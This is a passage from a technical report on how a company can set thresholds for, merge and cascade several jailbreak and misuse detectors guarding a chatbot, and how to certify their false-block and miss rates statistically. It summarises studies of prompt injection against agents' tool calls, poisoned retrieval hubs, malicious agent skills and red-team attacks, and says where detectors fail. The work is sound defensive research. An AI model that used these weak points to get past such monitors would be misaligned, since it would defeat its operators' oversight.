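| bge-m3 | 0.480 | 0.600 | 0.61 | 49% | 13% |
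| gemini-embedding-001 | 0.542 | 0.731 | 0.67 | 89% | 73% |

With text-embedding-3-large, a threshold of 0.5 would miss more than half of the attacks, but with gemini-embedding-001 it would refuse even some messages on unrelated topics. A threshold of 0.55 refused 55% of the harmless messages with the Gemini model and none with text-embedding-3-large.

The separate thresholds roughly equalise false alarms, but detection still ranges from 47% to 89%. Equal false-alarm rates make each detector equally likely to flag a harmless user, but they don't give the company equal protection against the events the detectors look for. API7's figures are also imprecise, since 5% of 40 messages is two, and two refusals in 40 are compatible with a true rate of about 15%.

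### Searching for thresholds together

Fixed shares ignore overlap, so the checkpoint often blocks fewer harmless messages than the budget allows. The company can measure the overlap by running every detector on the same 10,000 harmless messages and keeping all the scores. With the unequal shares above, A flags about 60 messages, B 20, C 10 and D 10. If 12 of B's 20 are also among A's 60 and no others overlap, the checkpoint blocks 88 messages instead of 100, and the company can lower one of its thresholds.

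A joint search tries combinations of thresholds directly. With 20 candidate thresholds each for A, B and C, and three for D, there are 24,000 combinations. For each one, the company counts how many harmless messages the checkpoint would block and measures how much harm it would prevent on a set of labelled attacks. It then picks the combination that prevents the most harm within the budget. The search takes little compute because each detector only has to run once on each message.

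But the winner of such a search looks better than it is, because some of the 24,000 combinations stay within the budget on these particular messages by luck, and the search is more likely to pick them. The company could check the winner on fresh messages, but if it fails and the company tries the runner-up on those same messages, the runner-up could pass by luck too.

A smaller search multiplies all the shares by one number, which keeps their proportions the same. The company raises that number until the checkpoint blocks 100 of the 10,000 messages. This uses up the rest of the budget, but it doesn't test whether other proportions would work better.

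### Conformal risk control

Conformal risk control sets one adjustable number so that an average error stays below a target. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, developed it for any loss that can only fall as the setting becomes more cautious about making that error. For false blocks, "more cautious" means higher thresholds. The company would proceed as follows:

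1. Collect n harmless messages that played no part in choosing the detectors' shares.
2. For each candidate setting, record a loss for each message, which is 1 if the checkpoint blocks it and 0 if not.
3. Choose the strictest setting at which (false blocks + 1) / (n + 1) is no more than the target.

With 9,999 messages and a target of 1%, the checkpoint may block at most 99 of them. The extra 1 in the formula counts the next message as blocked. If that message comes from the same source as the others, the guarantee then follows as it does for the benign p-value.

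For a single detector with a yes-or-no loss, the two methods give the same threshold. Conformal risk control also handles losses of different sizes. For example, the company could count a refusal as 1 and a needless redaction as 0.2, and limit the average loss.

The method requires the loss to move in only one direction as thresholds rise. Under the any-alarm rule it does, because raising thresholds can only remove blocks. It may not if one detector can cancel another's alarm, as GLiGuard's refusal check does, since raising the threshold for "refusal" could bring blocks back. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that the method can then miss its target by almost any amount. To fix this, they assign each message its worst loss at the current setting or any more cautious one. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) compares this with a gentler correction to the average loss,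 and notes that the latter is guaranteed only as the amount of data grows without limit.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, proves that a guarantee of this kind still holds when scores are merged, if the operator fits the merging formula on data separate from the calibration set.

As with the benign p-value, the guarantee holds only on average over possible calibration sets. For example, Angelopoulos and colleagues set a 10% limit on the share of polyp pixels that a model missed in medical images. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, the average was 9.87%, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many individual splits probably exceeded 10%.

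### Learn-then-Test

A company may want to be confident about the calibration set it actually has. Learn-then-Test offers this, and it doesn't need the loss to move in one direction. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each candidate setting as something to be proved safe:

1. List the candidate settings before looking at the calibration data.
2. For each one, assume that its true error rate is above the target, and calculate how likely it would then be to do as well as it did on the calibration data. This probability is also called a p-value, but it judges a setting, not a message.
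3. Accept the settings whose p-values are small enough after a correction for the number of tests.
4. Choose whichever accepted setting does best on another measure, such as attacks caught.

With a tolerance of 5%, there is at least a 95% chance that every accepted setting meets the target. The company can therefore choose any of them, and the guarantee still holds even if the chosen setting looked best partly by chance.

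Suppose the company tests one setting on 10,000 harmless messages with a target of 1%. The setting passes if it blocks at most 83 of them. Conformal risk control would accept 99, because it doesn't require the same confidence in this particular sample. If the company tests 1,000 candidate settings, the Bonferroni correction divides the allowed 5% chance of error by 1,000, and each setting may block at most 63 messages.

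Testing the candidates in a fixed order avoids this penalty. The company sets the order in advance, starting with the setting least likely to block harmless messages and moving towards stricter ones. It tests each at the full 5% and stops at the first failure. The limit stays at 83, but if the order is badly chosen, testing may stop before it reaches the best settings.

A setting can be a vector of thresholds, one for each detector, and the test is the same as for a single threshold. For each of the 24,000 combinations, the company checks whether the checkpoint as a whole blocks too many harmless messages. Overlap between detectors needs no separate treatment, because a harmless message that sets off three detectors still counts as one false block.

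Learn-then-Test can also impose several limits at once, such as at most 1% false blocks and at most 25% missed jailbreaks. A combination of thresholds then has to pass the test for each limit, so its overall p-value is the larger of the two tests' p-values. Conformal risk control with one adjustable number can't do this, because raising the thresholds reduces false blocks but increases misses. If no combination passes, the company needs more data, better detectors or looser limits.

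The main difficulty is the number of threshold combinations. Angelopoulos and colleagues used one threshold to reject unfamiliar images and another to decide how many labels to give the rest. They allowed 5% false rejections and 1% missing labels, and had about a million pairs of thresholds to test on 8,000 images. A Bonferroni correction for a million tests would be severe, so they passed the error allowance from each accepted pair to its neighbours. Their system broke a limit in about 10% of repeated trials, the failure rate they had chosen, and still rejected over 99% of the unfamiliar images they tried.

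### How many messages a guarantee needs

If a checkpoint's true false-block rate is r, the chance that it blocks none of n harmless messages is (1 − r)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for r gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence:

r = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), or about 3/n

So a company that wants to certify a rate of 0.1% needs about 3,000 harmless messages and no false blocks. Even at 0.1%, its checkpoint could refuse 999 harmless requests a day. Each false block in the sample raises the requirement:

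| False blocks seen | Highest plausible rate | Messages needed to certify 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.0/n | 3,000 |
| 1 | 4.7/n | 4,700 |
| 2 | 6.3/n | 6,300 |
| 5 | 10.5/n | 10,500 |

The 3,000 messages are a minimum. A checkpoint with a true rate of 0.05%, half the target, has only a 22% chance of getting through them without a false block.

Certifying the combined verdict takes less data than certifying each detector. To certify five detectors at an alarm rate of at most 0.2% each, with 95% confidence in all five together, the company would need about 2,300 messages with no alarms. It would need only about 300 to certify the whole checkpoint at 1%.

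Harmless messages are also easy to find. In a random sample of 10,000 requests, only about ten are jailbreaks. If nobody removes them and A catches eight, the measured false-block rate is 0.08 percentage points too high. That error is small and on the safe side if the target is 1%, but it is most of the allowed rate if the target is 0.1%. Certifying that a detector misses at most 1% of jailbreaks takes about 300 jailbreaks with no misses, and somebody would have to read about 300,000 random messages to find that many. Operators therefore tend to test on attacks from benchmarks or their own staff, which may not resemble the ones they receive.

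### Separate limits for different parts of a tool call

Two studies from 2026 apply these methods to missed attacks. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) sets thresholds for the arguments in an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient and body of an email. Text from a web page may legitimately influence the body but shouldn't determine the recipient. The detector scores how much more an argument resembles untrusted text than it resembles the user's request, and allows the argument if the score is low enough.

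A single limit on violations across all arguments can hide failures in the arguments that matter most. Recipients, accounts and other targets made up about 12% of the arguments, so a 1% limit on the average could permit violations in about 8% of targets. In one test with GPT-4o, a 10% overall limit let through violations in 10.5% of targets. In another, with GPT-4o-mini, violations got through in only 2.9% of all arguments, but these included every target under attack.

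Rahman and colleagues therefore used conformal risk control separately for each role, with a limit of 1% or 2% on targets. The table shows averages over recorded runs from six language models.

| Defence | Attacks that got through | Tasks still completed | Harmless arguments blocked or changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 35.1% | 0% |
| Fixed threshold, modelled on a defence called PACT | 2.1% | 27.2% | 6.6% |
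| One 10% limit for all arguments | 6.0% | 27.4% | 16.4% |
| A separate limit for each role | 0% | 9.9% | 30.6% |

The separate limits stopped every attack, but they blocked or changed nearly a third of the harmless arguments. The guarantee caps only missed violations, so a weak detector can meet it by blocking a great deal. Replacing suspicious values with trusted ones, instead of rejecting the call, raised task completion to 25.2%. Rahman and colleagues estimated these effects from recordings, so the agents could not respond to a block.

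Passwords and other credentials were too rare to certify separately. A 1% limit at 95% confidence needs about 300 examples, but each model's calibration data contained at most 22, and all six models together had about 91. Rahman and colleagues had to pool credentials with targets and commands, so the guarantee covers the average of that group.

The share of attacks in the data also matters, because the main guarantee counts violations among all arguments in a role. In the test, 85–94% of the targets were under attack. But at the company's rate of 1 jailbreak in 1,000 requests, a checkpoint that allowed everything would meet a 1% limit on violations counted this way. Rahman and colleagues also describe a version that counts only attacked arguments, which such a company would need.

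### Certifying a judge's instructions

Some language-model judges answer only "block" or "allow", so there is no score to threshold. Jawad, Landeau and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Certified Prompt Optimization for LLM-as-a-Judge Guardrails*, change the judge's instructions instead. They generate 20 versions, use Learn-then-Test with a Bonferroni correction to certify the ones that miss few enough attacks, and keep the certified version that allows the most harmless content. They also try rewriting the instructions in response to the test results, revealing only limited information about each result to avoid fitting the instructions to the certification data.

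The table shows results for GPT-4o-mini on documents with and without hidden instructions. Jawad and colleagues used 903 attacks and 897 harmless documents for certification at 90% confidence, and used separate documents for the final test. With its original instructions, the model missed 60% of attacks and allowed 90% of harmless documents.

| Limit on missed attacks | Best of 20 versions: attacks missed | Best of 20 versions: harmless allowed | Rewritten: attacks missed | Rewritten: harmless allowed |
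|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 6% | 84% | 2% | 58% |
| 20% | 12% | 86% | 11% | 86% |
| 30% | 25% | 88% | 20% | 86% |

Every certified version in the study met its limit on the final test. To check that this wasn't luck, Jawad and colleagues repeated the rewriting method on 50 new splits of the data. At the 20% limit, it certified instructions on 49 splits, and all 49 met the limit. The average miss rate was 9%, less than half the limit, which suggests that the method is cautious.

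Choosing among 20 versions is even more cautious when samples are small. On a second dataset, with only 149 attacks for certification, a version could miss at most five (3.4%) to be certified at the 10% limit. None of the 20 met that requirement with either of the two judges. Across two judges, two datasets and three limits, choosing among 20 versions found nothing to certify in four of the twelve cases, while rewriting always found something.

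The guarantee makes it likely that the chosen version will allow nearly as much harmless content as the best certified version, but every certified version may still refuse a lot of it, because the guarantee sets no fixed limit on false blocks. Even the best versions in the table refuse at least 12% of harmless documents, which would be about 120,000 requests a day at the company's volume.

### Why attackers weaken the guarantee

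All these guarantees hold only if new messages resemble the calibration data. Ordinary traffic changes when a company launches a product or gains users in another country. In API7's test, the median attack score with text-embedding-3-large fell from 0.487 to 0.378 when the messages were in Chinese and the examples in English, and harmless scores may shift between languages too. But harmless users don't try to trigger the alarms, and the company can recalibrate on a fresh sample every week.

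Attackers can keep trying until they find something the detectors miss. If a checkpoint misses 10% of attacks and each attempt is independent, an attacker who makes 20 attempts has an 88% chance of getting at least one through. Jawad and colleagues tested repeated attempts by rewording 30 attacks up to 100 times each. The share of attacks that eventually got through reached 80% with instructions from two ordinary optimisation methods, but stayed at or below 7% with the rewritten instructions certified at 10%. This is encouraging, but the certified instructions also refused 42% of harmless documents, and Jawad and colleagues say their guarantee doesn't cover repeated attempts.

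Conformal risk control can cover some deliberate changes to inputs by assigning each calibration item its worst loss over a set of possible alterations (Angelopoulos et al.). A company could include misspellings or unusual capitalization in that set. The guarantee covers only the alterations in the set, and an attacker can use others.

A guarantee can also fail without an attacker if the data changes. Kotte tested language models on tasks such as answering questions and extracting names. Thresholds set by conformal risk control on one dataset missed their target on 14 of 16 transfers to another. These were hard cases, where the model's ordinary error rate was already above the target.

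Recalibration restores a guarantee once the company has labelled examples of the new attacks, but it doesn't improve the detector. Rahman and colleagues tested this with attacks in which the attacker's chosen value no longer appeared word for word in the text the agent read. The detector became worse than guessing at spotting altered targets (AUROC 0.39). A threshold kept from the earlier attacks let through violations in 4.8% of targets on average, and in 60% in the worst case. After recalibration, the separate limits kept violations below 0.1%, but only by blocking or changing 84% of the harmless arguments.

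## When is it sound to merge scores into one number?

Even well-chosen thresholds ignore how far a score falls below them, but merging scores can take near misses into account. The company computes one number from A's and B's scores and compares it with one threshold.

Three conditions have to hold before the merged number means much:

- All the scores are evidence about one event. A and B both look for jailbreaks. C's score can join them as weak evidence of a jailbreak, but C still needs a threshold of its own if the company also wants to block abuse.
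- The detectors judge the same content. If A reads the user's message and another classifier reads the chatbot's reply, a high score from A and a low one from the other may both be right, because the chatbot may have refused.
- Somebody has run all the detectors on the same labelled examples. Separate tests show how often A and B each fire, but not how often they fire together. On the company's harmless messages, that could be anything from never to 9,990 times a day.

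### The best rule for a given number of false alarms

Each message produces some combination of detector outputs x, such as "A fires and B does not". Let P₁(x) be the share of jailbreaks that produce x and P₀(x) the share of harmless messages that do. Blocking every message with that combination raises the detection rate by P₁(x) and the false-alarm rate by P₀(x). A company with a fixed limit on its false-alarm rate should therefore block the combinations with the highest likelihood ratio, P₁(x)/P₀(x), first and continue in descending order until it reaches the limit.

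The Neyman–Pearson lemma, which the statisticians Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson published in 1933, states that no other rule with the same false-alarm rate or a lower one catches more. The proof compares two rules. Let R* block every combination with a ratio above some number t, and let R be any rule with no more false alarms than R*. Whatever R* blocks and R allows has a ratio above t. Whatever R blocks and R* allows has a ratio of t or less. The combinations that both rules block cancel out, so

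P₁(R*) − P₁(R) ≥ t × [P₀(R*) − P₀(R)] ≥ 0

The lemma applies to scores as well as alarms, but the company would then need to know how common each combination of scores is. If each detector's scores are divided into ten bands, two detectors have 100 combinations and five have 100,000. Most of the 100,000 would never appear among 1,000 jailbreaks a day.

Independence makes the problem manageable. Suppose that among jailbreaks, A's output gives no information about B's, and that the same holds among harmless messages. (Over all traffic, A and B will still tend to fire together, because both respond to jailbreaks.) The joint ratio is then the product of the separate ones, and its logarithm is a sum:

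log LR = log LR(A) + log LR(B)

Adding up the scores can be the best possible rule if each score is the logarithm of a likelihood ratio and the detectors' scores are independent of one another both among harmful inputs and among harmless ones.

### A and B together

If A and B are independent within each group, the company can multiply their detection rates and their false-alarm rates. Both fire on 0.80 × 0.70 = 56% of jailbreaks and 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.01% of harmless messages, a ratio of 5,600. The table covers all four combinations. In its last column, H is the harm of letting a jailbreak through and F is the harm of refusing a harmless request.

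| A | B | Likelihood ratio | Jailbreaks a day | Harmless messages a day | Chance of a jailbreak | Block if H/F is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fires | Fires | 5,600 | 560 | 100 | 85% | 0.18 |
| Fires | Silent | 24 | 240 | 9,890 | 2.4% | 41 |
| Silent | Fires | 14 | 140 | 9,890 | 1.4% | 71 |
| Silent | Silent | 0.06 | 60 | 979,120 | 0.006% | 16,300 |

Before B's result is known, an alarm from A means a 7.4% chance of a jailbreak. That chance rises to 85% if B also raises an alarm and falls to 2.4% if it doesn't. The any-alarm rule blocks the message in both cases.

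If letting a jailbreak through is 100 times as bad as refusing a harmless request, the company should block all of the first three rows, as the any-alarm rule does. If the probabilities stay the same but letting a jailbreak through is only 50 times as bad, it should block whenever A fires, whether or not B does. At 10 times as bad, it should block only when both fire.

The best policy changes again when human review is an option. Suppose, as before, that H is 50, F is 1, and a review adds 0.2 to the loss and always gives the right answer. The policy with the lowest expected loss is then to block a message when both detectors fire, review it when only one does, and allow it otherwise. Reviewers would have to read about 20,160 messages a day.

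### A silent detector can still be evidence of a jailbreak

If the company looks only at alarms, the pirate message belongs in the table's second row, at 2.4%, but this ignores B's actual score. B gave the message a logit of 1.2, which the Platt curve fitted earlier converts to a 1.5% chance of a jailbreak when the base rate is 0.1%, a likelihood ratio of about 15. B's score is therefore evidence for a jailbreak, even though it is too low to make B fire. On this curve, a score from B is evidence against a jailbreak only below about −1.3.

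A's score of 0.80 has a ratio of 40. Multiplied together, the two ratios give about 600, and the chance of a jailbreak comes to about 38%. In logarithms, 3.7 + 2.7 = 6.4, and the company should block when the sum exceeds

ln(999 × F/H)

That limit is 3.0 if H is 50 and F is 1, and 4.6 if H is 10 instead. The message is over the limit in both cases, but A's alarm alone would have justified blocking it only when H is 50.

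Both calculations assume A and B are independent. If a foul-mouthed pirate who never refuses an order tends to raise both scores whether or not the user means any harm, 38% is too high.

### Weighted votes

Some vendors' detectors return only a flag, so there are no scores to merge. Zeineddine Chair and Pramod Varshney worked out the best way to combine such verdicts in 1986, for networks of sensors that each report yes or no to a central station. Their rule gives each detector two weights, which depend on its detection rate d and its false-alarm rate f:

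- If the detector fires, add ln(d/f).
- If it is silent, add ln((1 − d)/(1 − f)), which is negative for any detector better than chance.

The station decides "yes" if the total is above a threshold. Chair and Varshney treated both kinds of error as equally bad, but the threshold ln(999 × F/H) works here too. The table gives the weights for jailbreaks. The weights are based on C firing on 3% of jailbreaks and 1% of harmless messages, as before, and on the assumption that E, the detector of secret keys, matches 1% of each.

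| Detector | Weight if it fires | Weight if it is silent |
|---|---|---|
| A | +4.38 | −1.60 |
| B | +4.25 | −1.19 |
| C | +1.10 | −0.02 |
| E | 0 | 0 |

With H at 50 and F at 1, the threshold is 2.99. If only A fires, the total is 3.17 and the company blocks. If only B fires, it is 2.63 and the company allows the message, because A's silence counts for more than B's. If B and C both fire, the total is 3.75, enough to block. E drops out of the jailbreak decision by itself, without anybody having to notice that it is irrelevant. (The company would still redact any key that E finds.)

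Counting votes is a special case of this rule. If every detector had the same two error rates, all the weights would be equal, and the rule would block whenever at least k of the n detectors fired, with k depending on the base rate and how bad each kind of error is. However, the weights assume that the detectors are independent, so two near-copies of A would count as two independent pieces of evidence. The weights also become outdated whenever someone changes a detector's threshold, because that changes d and f.

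### Learning the weights from examples

Logistic regression chooses the weights by looking at labelled examples instead of assuming independence. It computes

f = a₀ + a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ

from the detectors' scores s₁ to sₙ, and picks the values of a that best predict the labels. (Anthropic also uses a weighted sum of logits, from a probe and a classifier.)

Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues fit this formula to biometric matchers using a method that suits rare events. They average the prediction errors separately for each class, then weight the averages by a chosen base rate, 50% by default. They also subtract that base rate's contribution from the output, so f is a log-likelihood ratio regardless of how many examples of each class they had. The fitting problem has a single best solution, so the software won't get stuck on a poor one.

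Logistic regression partly corrects for dependence between detectors. If detector B were an exact copy of detector A, adding their log ratios would count the same evidence twice, while logistic regression would split one detector's weight between them. But each detector gets only one fixed weight, so the model can't account for B's score being informative when A is unsure and redundant when A is confident. Logistic regression also assumes that each extra point of a detector's score adds the same amount of evidence, which is a better assumption for logits than for scores between 0 and 1.

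Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues tested the method by matching visible-light photographs of the area around the eye with near-infrared ones. They used nine matchers, trained on 30 people and tested on 90, and set each system to accept one impostor in 10,000. The best single matcher wrongly rejected 0.88% of genuine matches. Combining two matchers with logistic regression cut this to 0.47%. The best average of two or three matchers, after z-score scaling, reached 0.57%.

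With 11,520 genuine comparisons, those rates correspond to about 101, 54 and 66 wrong rejections. Logistic regression therefore made about a dozen fewer wrong rejections than a plain average. The researchers also tried every possible combination and reported the ones that did best on the test images, which makes all the merged results look better than they should.

They also found that fitting all the method's weights together worked better than calibrating each matcher separately and adding up the log ratios as if the matchers were independent. One would expect this if matchers that look at the same pictures share some of their mistakes.

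Separate calibration helps when a detector fails. If B times out, the company can leave out B's term, and the remaining sum is still a log likelihood ratio. This works only if timeouts are about as common on jailbreaks as on harmless messages. If attackers can cause timeouts, a timeout is evidence and should have its own weight.

### When there are only harmless examples

A company with no labelled jailbreaks can't calculate a likelihood ratio, but it can merge benign p-values. The merged result measures how likely a harmless message would be to produce a set of p-values at least this unusual. The detectors can look for different events because each p-value tests the same assumption, that the message is harmless, but the merged result doesn't show which event is the problem.

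Suppose three detectors give p-values of 0.01, 0.40 and 0.50. Bonferroni's method multiplies the smallest by the number of detectors, which gives 3 × 0.01 = 0.03. The statistician Ronald Fisher's method uses all three. It computes

X = −2 × (ln p₁ + ln p₂ + ln p₃)

If the p-values are independent and evenly spread between 0 and 1 for harmless messages, X follows a chi-squared distribution with six degrees of freedom (two per detector). Here X is 12.4, and a harmless message would reach that value 5.3% of the time, so Fisher's method doesn't flag the message at a 5% limit, although Bonferroni's does.

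| P-values | Fisher | Bonferroni |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01, 0.40, 0.50 | 0.053 | 0.03 |
| 0.10, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.032 | 0.30 |
| 0.006, 0.015 (A and B on the pirate message) | 0.0009 | 0.012 |

The second row shows the reverse disagreement. Fisher's method combines three mildly unusual results into stronger evidence, while Bonferroni's method uses only the smallest p-value. Bonferroni's method therefore suits an attack that one detector recognises clearly, and Fisher's suits an attack that every detector picks up faintly.

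Bonferroni's method also works however much the detectors overlap, while Fisher's assumes they are independent. If they aren't, its false-alarm rate can be far from the chosen limit. For example, if the three detectors were identical, Fisher's method with a 5% limit would flag a message whenever their shared p-value was 0.12 or less, which would happen for about 12% of harmless messages.

The company can avoid this problem by running all its detectors on a second set of harmless messages and calculating X for each one. It can then rank a new message's X among those values to get a benign p-value. The false-alarm rate is correct however much the detectors overlap, because they overlap in the same way on the second set.

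With all of these methods, a useless detector has as much influence as a good one, because benign p-values contain no information about jailbreaks.

### How people have merged scores in practice

Four published systems add or average several scores. *Sentra-Guard* (Hasan, Mehedi and colleagues, 2025) combines three detectors of harmful prompts: a trained classifier, a search for similar prompts in a database of known examples, and a general language model that judges whether the label "harmful" fits the prompt. *SRD-GUARD* (Wang, Wan and Wang, 2026) uses four language models to rate a prompt's risk from 0 to 10. The models also rate five rewrites of the prompt, which state the request more directly, without role-play or excuses.

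The other two systems inspect material that chatbots and agents rely on. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala et al., 2026) scans the document collections that chatbots search. It looks for hubs, which are documents that appear in the results for unusually many queries, because an attacker can craft a hub to spread false or malicious text. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (Hossain, Puppala et al., 2026) scores skills, which are shared add-on packages for AI agents. A language model grades each skill from 0 to 3 on five properties: how easily outside text can hijack it, how sensitive its data is, how hard its actions are to undo, how far the damage could spread, and how much more dangerous it becomes when combined with other skills.

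| System | Merged score | Weights | Cut-offs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hasan and colleagues | Weighted sum of three scores | Values not given | One threshold, tuned on the main dataset |
| Wang and colleagues | Mean of four ratings | Equal | 3 and 6 out of 10 |
| Habler and colleagues | Weighted sum of five signals | 1.0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 by default | 98th and 99th percentiles |
| Hossain and colleagues | Weighted sum of five grades, divided by 2.7 | 2 for hijacking, spread and combination; 1.5 for data and irreversibility | 4 and 7 out of 10 |

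None of the four papers describes fitting the weights to labelled examples or testing whether the scores are calibrated. Hasan and colleagues nevertheless call their classifier's output a calibrated probability, and they add it to a similarity score, which isn't a probability.

Hossain and colleagues justify their weights by arguing that hijacking, spread and combination with other skills are the main sources of risk, while sensitive data and irreversible actions only make an attack worse. Their results don't clearly support that order. For irreversibility, harmless skills averaged 0.14 and the seven categories of malicious skills averaged between 1.4 and 2.1. For hijacking, harmless skills averaged 0.86 and the malicious categories between 2.0 and 2.2. Irreversibility separated the two groups at least as well as hijacking did, so weights fitted to these skills might have favoured irreversibility.

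The hubness detector shows how a score's scale can act as a hidden weight. Habler and colleagues include an optional step that converts each signal to a range from 0 to 1 before adding, which would cap the total at 2.5. The hubs they planted scored between 13 and 17, so they evidently added at least some signals on their original scales. The main signal is a z-score with no upper limit. Another signal, which measures how widely a document's queries are spread across topics, runs from 0 to 1 and can add at most 0.3 to the total.

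Even so, the spread signal helped in one test with ten planted hubs. Reviewers who checked the ten highest-scoring documents found eight hubs with the main signal alone and all ten when the spread signal was added. Those hubs were designed to appear for queries of every kind, and their spread averaged 0.92. Hubs aimed at a single topic averaged only 0.06, so the spread signal makes them look less suspicious.

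Habler and colleagues then put ten single-topic hubs in a collection with 15 harmless documents that many kinds of query retrieved. The harmless documents took all the top places, and the scan found none of the planted hubs. It found all ten when it used only queries about the targeted topic. The two kinds of hub are different events, and one sum with fixed positive weights couldn't rank both highly.

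The skill score merges things that are even less alike, because it adds how easily an attack could happen to how bad it would be, whereas expected harm is the product of the two. Consider a skill that obeys any text it reads and has access to private keys, with grades of 3 for hijacking and data and 0 for the rest. It scores (6 + 4.5)/2.7 = 3.9, which counts as benign, so it isn't tested in an isolated environment, as suspicious skills are. A rigid payroll tool that accepts no free text might get 0 for hijacking, 3 for data, 3 for irreversibility, 1 for spread and 0 for combination, which gives it a score of 4.1 and makes it suspicious. A language model might well give the first skill a higher grade for combination, but the formula doesn't guarantee that.

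Most tests of these systems don't isolate the effect of merging. Hasan and colleagues come closest to meeting the first two conditions, since all three of their detectors look for harmful prompts in the same translated text. They report 99.98% accuracy, compared with 88.76% for the general language model alone. But they don't report results for the trained classifier alone, so it's unclear what the other two detectors add to it. Some of their figures are also hard to reconcile. They set aside 15% of about 28,000 prompts for testing, or about 4,200, but report results on 24,145. The whole system averages 47 milliseconds per prompt, even though the language model inside it takes 385 when it runs alone.

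Hossain and colleagues' system flagged all 78 malicious skills in their benchmark and none of the 22 harmless ones. With the same formula, the share of skills judged vulnerable ranged from 35% to 95% depending on which language model did the grading, so the weights mattered less than the grades.

### Dilution, and the case for a plain average

Suppose four detectors score a message 10, 1, 1 and 1. The mean is 3.25, below the 6 at which Wang and colleagues block a prompt. Whether it is a mistake to let the message through depends on what the detectors measure. If all four rate the same risk on the same scale, three low scores are a good reason to doubt the high one. If they look for four different things, the low scores are not evidence against the high one, but they still lower the mean. Six more irrelevant detectors that each report 1 would lower it to 1.9. A sum of log likelihood ratios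 doesn't have this problem, because an irrelevant detector adds 0 and the total isn't divided by the number of detectors.

Wang and colleagues limit the damage by averaging only across models that answer the same question about the same text. Across the prompt and its five rewrites, they use the any-alarm rule, so a mean of 6 or more on any one version blocks the request, even if the other five look innocent.

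Their results also show that adding detectors to a plain average can make it worse. The table gives results for one type of attack, which hides requests in a cipher, on a chatbot without safety training.

| Models in the average | Attacks stopped | Harmless but sensitive requests refused |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 37% |
| 2 | 71% | 17% |
| 3 | 74% | 26% |
| 4 | 85% | 8% |
| 5 | 66% | 32% |

With the fifth model added, the system stopped fewer attacks and refused more harmless requests. If the new model had only been stricter than the others, the system should have stopped more attacks too, so the model probably made the ranking of prompts worse. Wang and colleagues use four models in their main results, which include this same attack, so the choice of four may partly reflect luck.

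Even with equal weights, a model that uses the whole range from 0 to 10 moves the mean much more than one that rates everything between 4 and 6. Converting each model's ratings to z-scores before averaging would even this out.

Despite these weaknesses, a plain average is often a sensible choice. It has no weights to fit, so it can't overfit to a small set of attacks. Averaging four equally good raters with independent errors halves the typical error. Alonso-Fernandez and colleagues note that simple rules have done very well in biometrics, sometimes better than trained ones. In their own test, the best average achieved about three quarters of the improvement that logistic regression did. It had 0.57% wrong rejections, compared with 0.56% for a trained linear classifier. With four matchers instead of three, the best average's rate rose to 0.66%, while logistic regression's stayed at 0.47%.

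If the company has only a few dozen labelled jailbreaks, it could start by averaging the z-scores of A and B, since both detect jailbreaks and have similar error rates. It could then set the threshold from the averaged scores of known harmless messages, which are plentiful. C, D and E would keep their own thresholds.

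## What have tests of merged scores and cascades found?

The best-documented tests of merged scores also use a cascade, in which a detector that needs little compute checks every item and passes only the suspicious ones to a detector that needs more. Merging and cascading have separate effects, so this section first covers cascades alone.

### What a cascade changes

Suppose the company's probe B costs almost nothing, because it reuses values the chatbot computes anyway, and its jailbreak classifier A is expensive. The company could run B on every message, run A only on the messages B flags, and block a message only if A fires too. Then:

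detection rate = share of jailbreaks B flags × share of those A catches

false-alarm rate = share of harmless messages B flags × share of those A flags

cost per message = cost of B + share of traffic B flags × cost of A

With B's threshold at 1.5, B misses 300 of the day's 1,000 jailbreaks, so they never reach A. The pirate message doesn't reach A either, because B scored it 1.2.

The company should therefore lower B's threshold. Suppose B flags 90% of jailbreaks and 5% of harmless messages with its threshold at a logit of −0.5. If B blocked messages by itself, it would refuse almost 50,000 harmless requests a day. In a cascade, each of those false alarms only triggers one run of A. The table is based on the assumption that A and B make independent errors. In the last row, A's threshold is also lower, so that it catches 92% of the jailbreaks and flags 5% of the harmless messages it receives.

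| Arrangement | Jailbreaks caught | Harmless messages refused | Messages A reads |
|---|---|---|---|
| A alone | 800 | 9,990 | 1,000,000 |
| B at 1.5, then A | 560 | 100 | 10,690 |
| B at −0.5, then A | 720 | 500 | 50,850 |
| B at −0.5, then A with a lower threshold | 828 | 2,500 | 50,850 |

The last arrangement is better than A alone in every column, but no setting of A can catch the 100 jailbreaks that B misses. The false-alarm figures may also be too low. If the harmless messages that B flags are the same ones that set off A, the third row could have as many as 9,990 refusals.

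Some cascades also let the first detector block a message when it gives a very high score, so later detectors can't correct its most confident false alarms either.

### Anthropic's probe and classifier

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe four systems that Anthropic built to stop people from getting help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In the newest one, a linear probe reads the activations of Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, while it writes a reply. If the probe's score passes a threshold, the request and the reply so far go to a classifier that Anthropic fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model. For these exchanges, the system computes

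final logit = 0.55 × probe logit + 0.45 × classifier logit

and refuses if the result is too high. Below the probe's threshold, the conversation continues without the classifier.

Cunningham and colleagues tested merging on about 7,000 exchanges from red-teamers, people whom Anthropic pays to look for ways past its safeguards. They set each detector and each merged pair to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot conversations, so no pair could do better just by refusing more. Merging the probe with the Haiku classifier let through the fewest attacks, far fewer than either alone. Merging the Haiku classifier with another classifier about a third of its size helped only a little, although it took more compute.

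This is probably because the probe adds more new information than a second classifier does. Cunningham and colleagues found a lower rank correlation between the probe and the Haiku classifier than between the two classifiers. Rank correlation is high when two detectors put the same items in nearly the same order.

The table compares the four systems. A serious vulnerability is a method that gets a system to answer at least six of eight forbidden questions, with each answer at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's.

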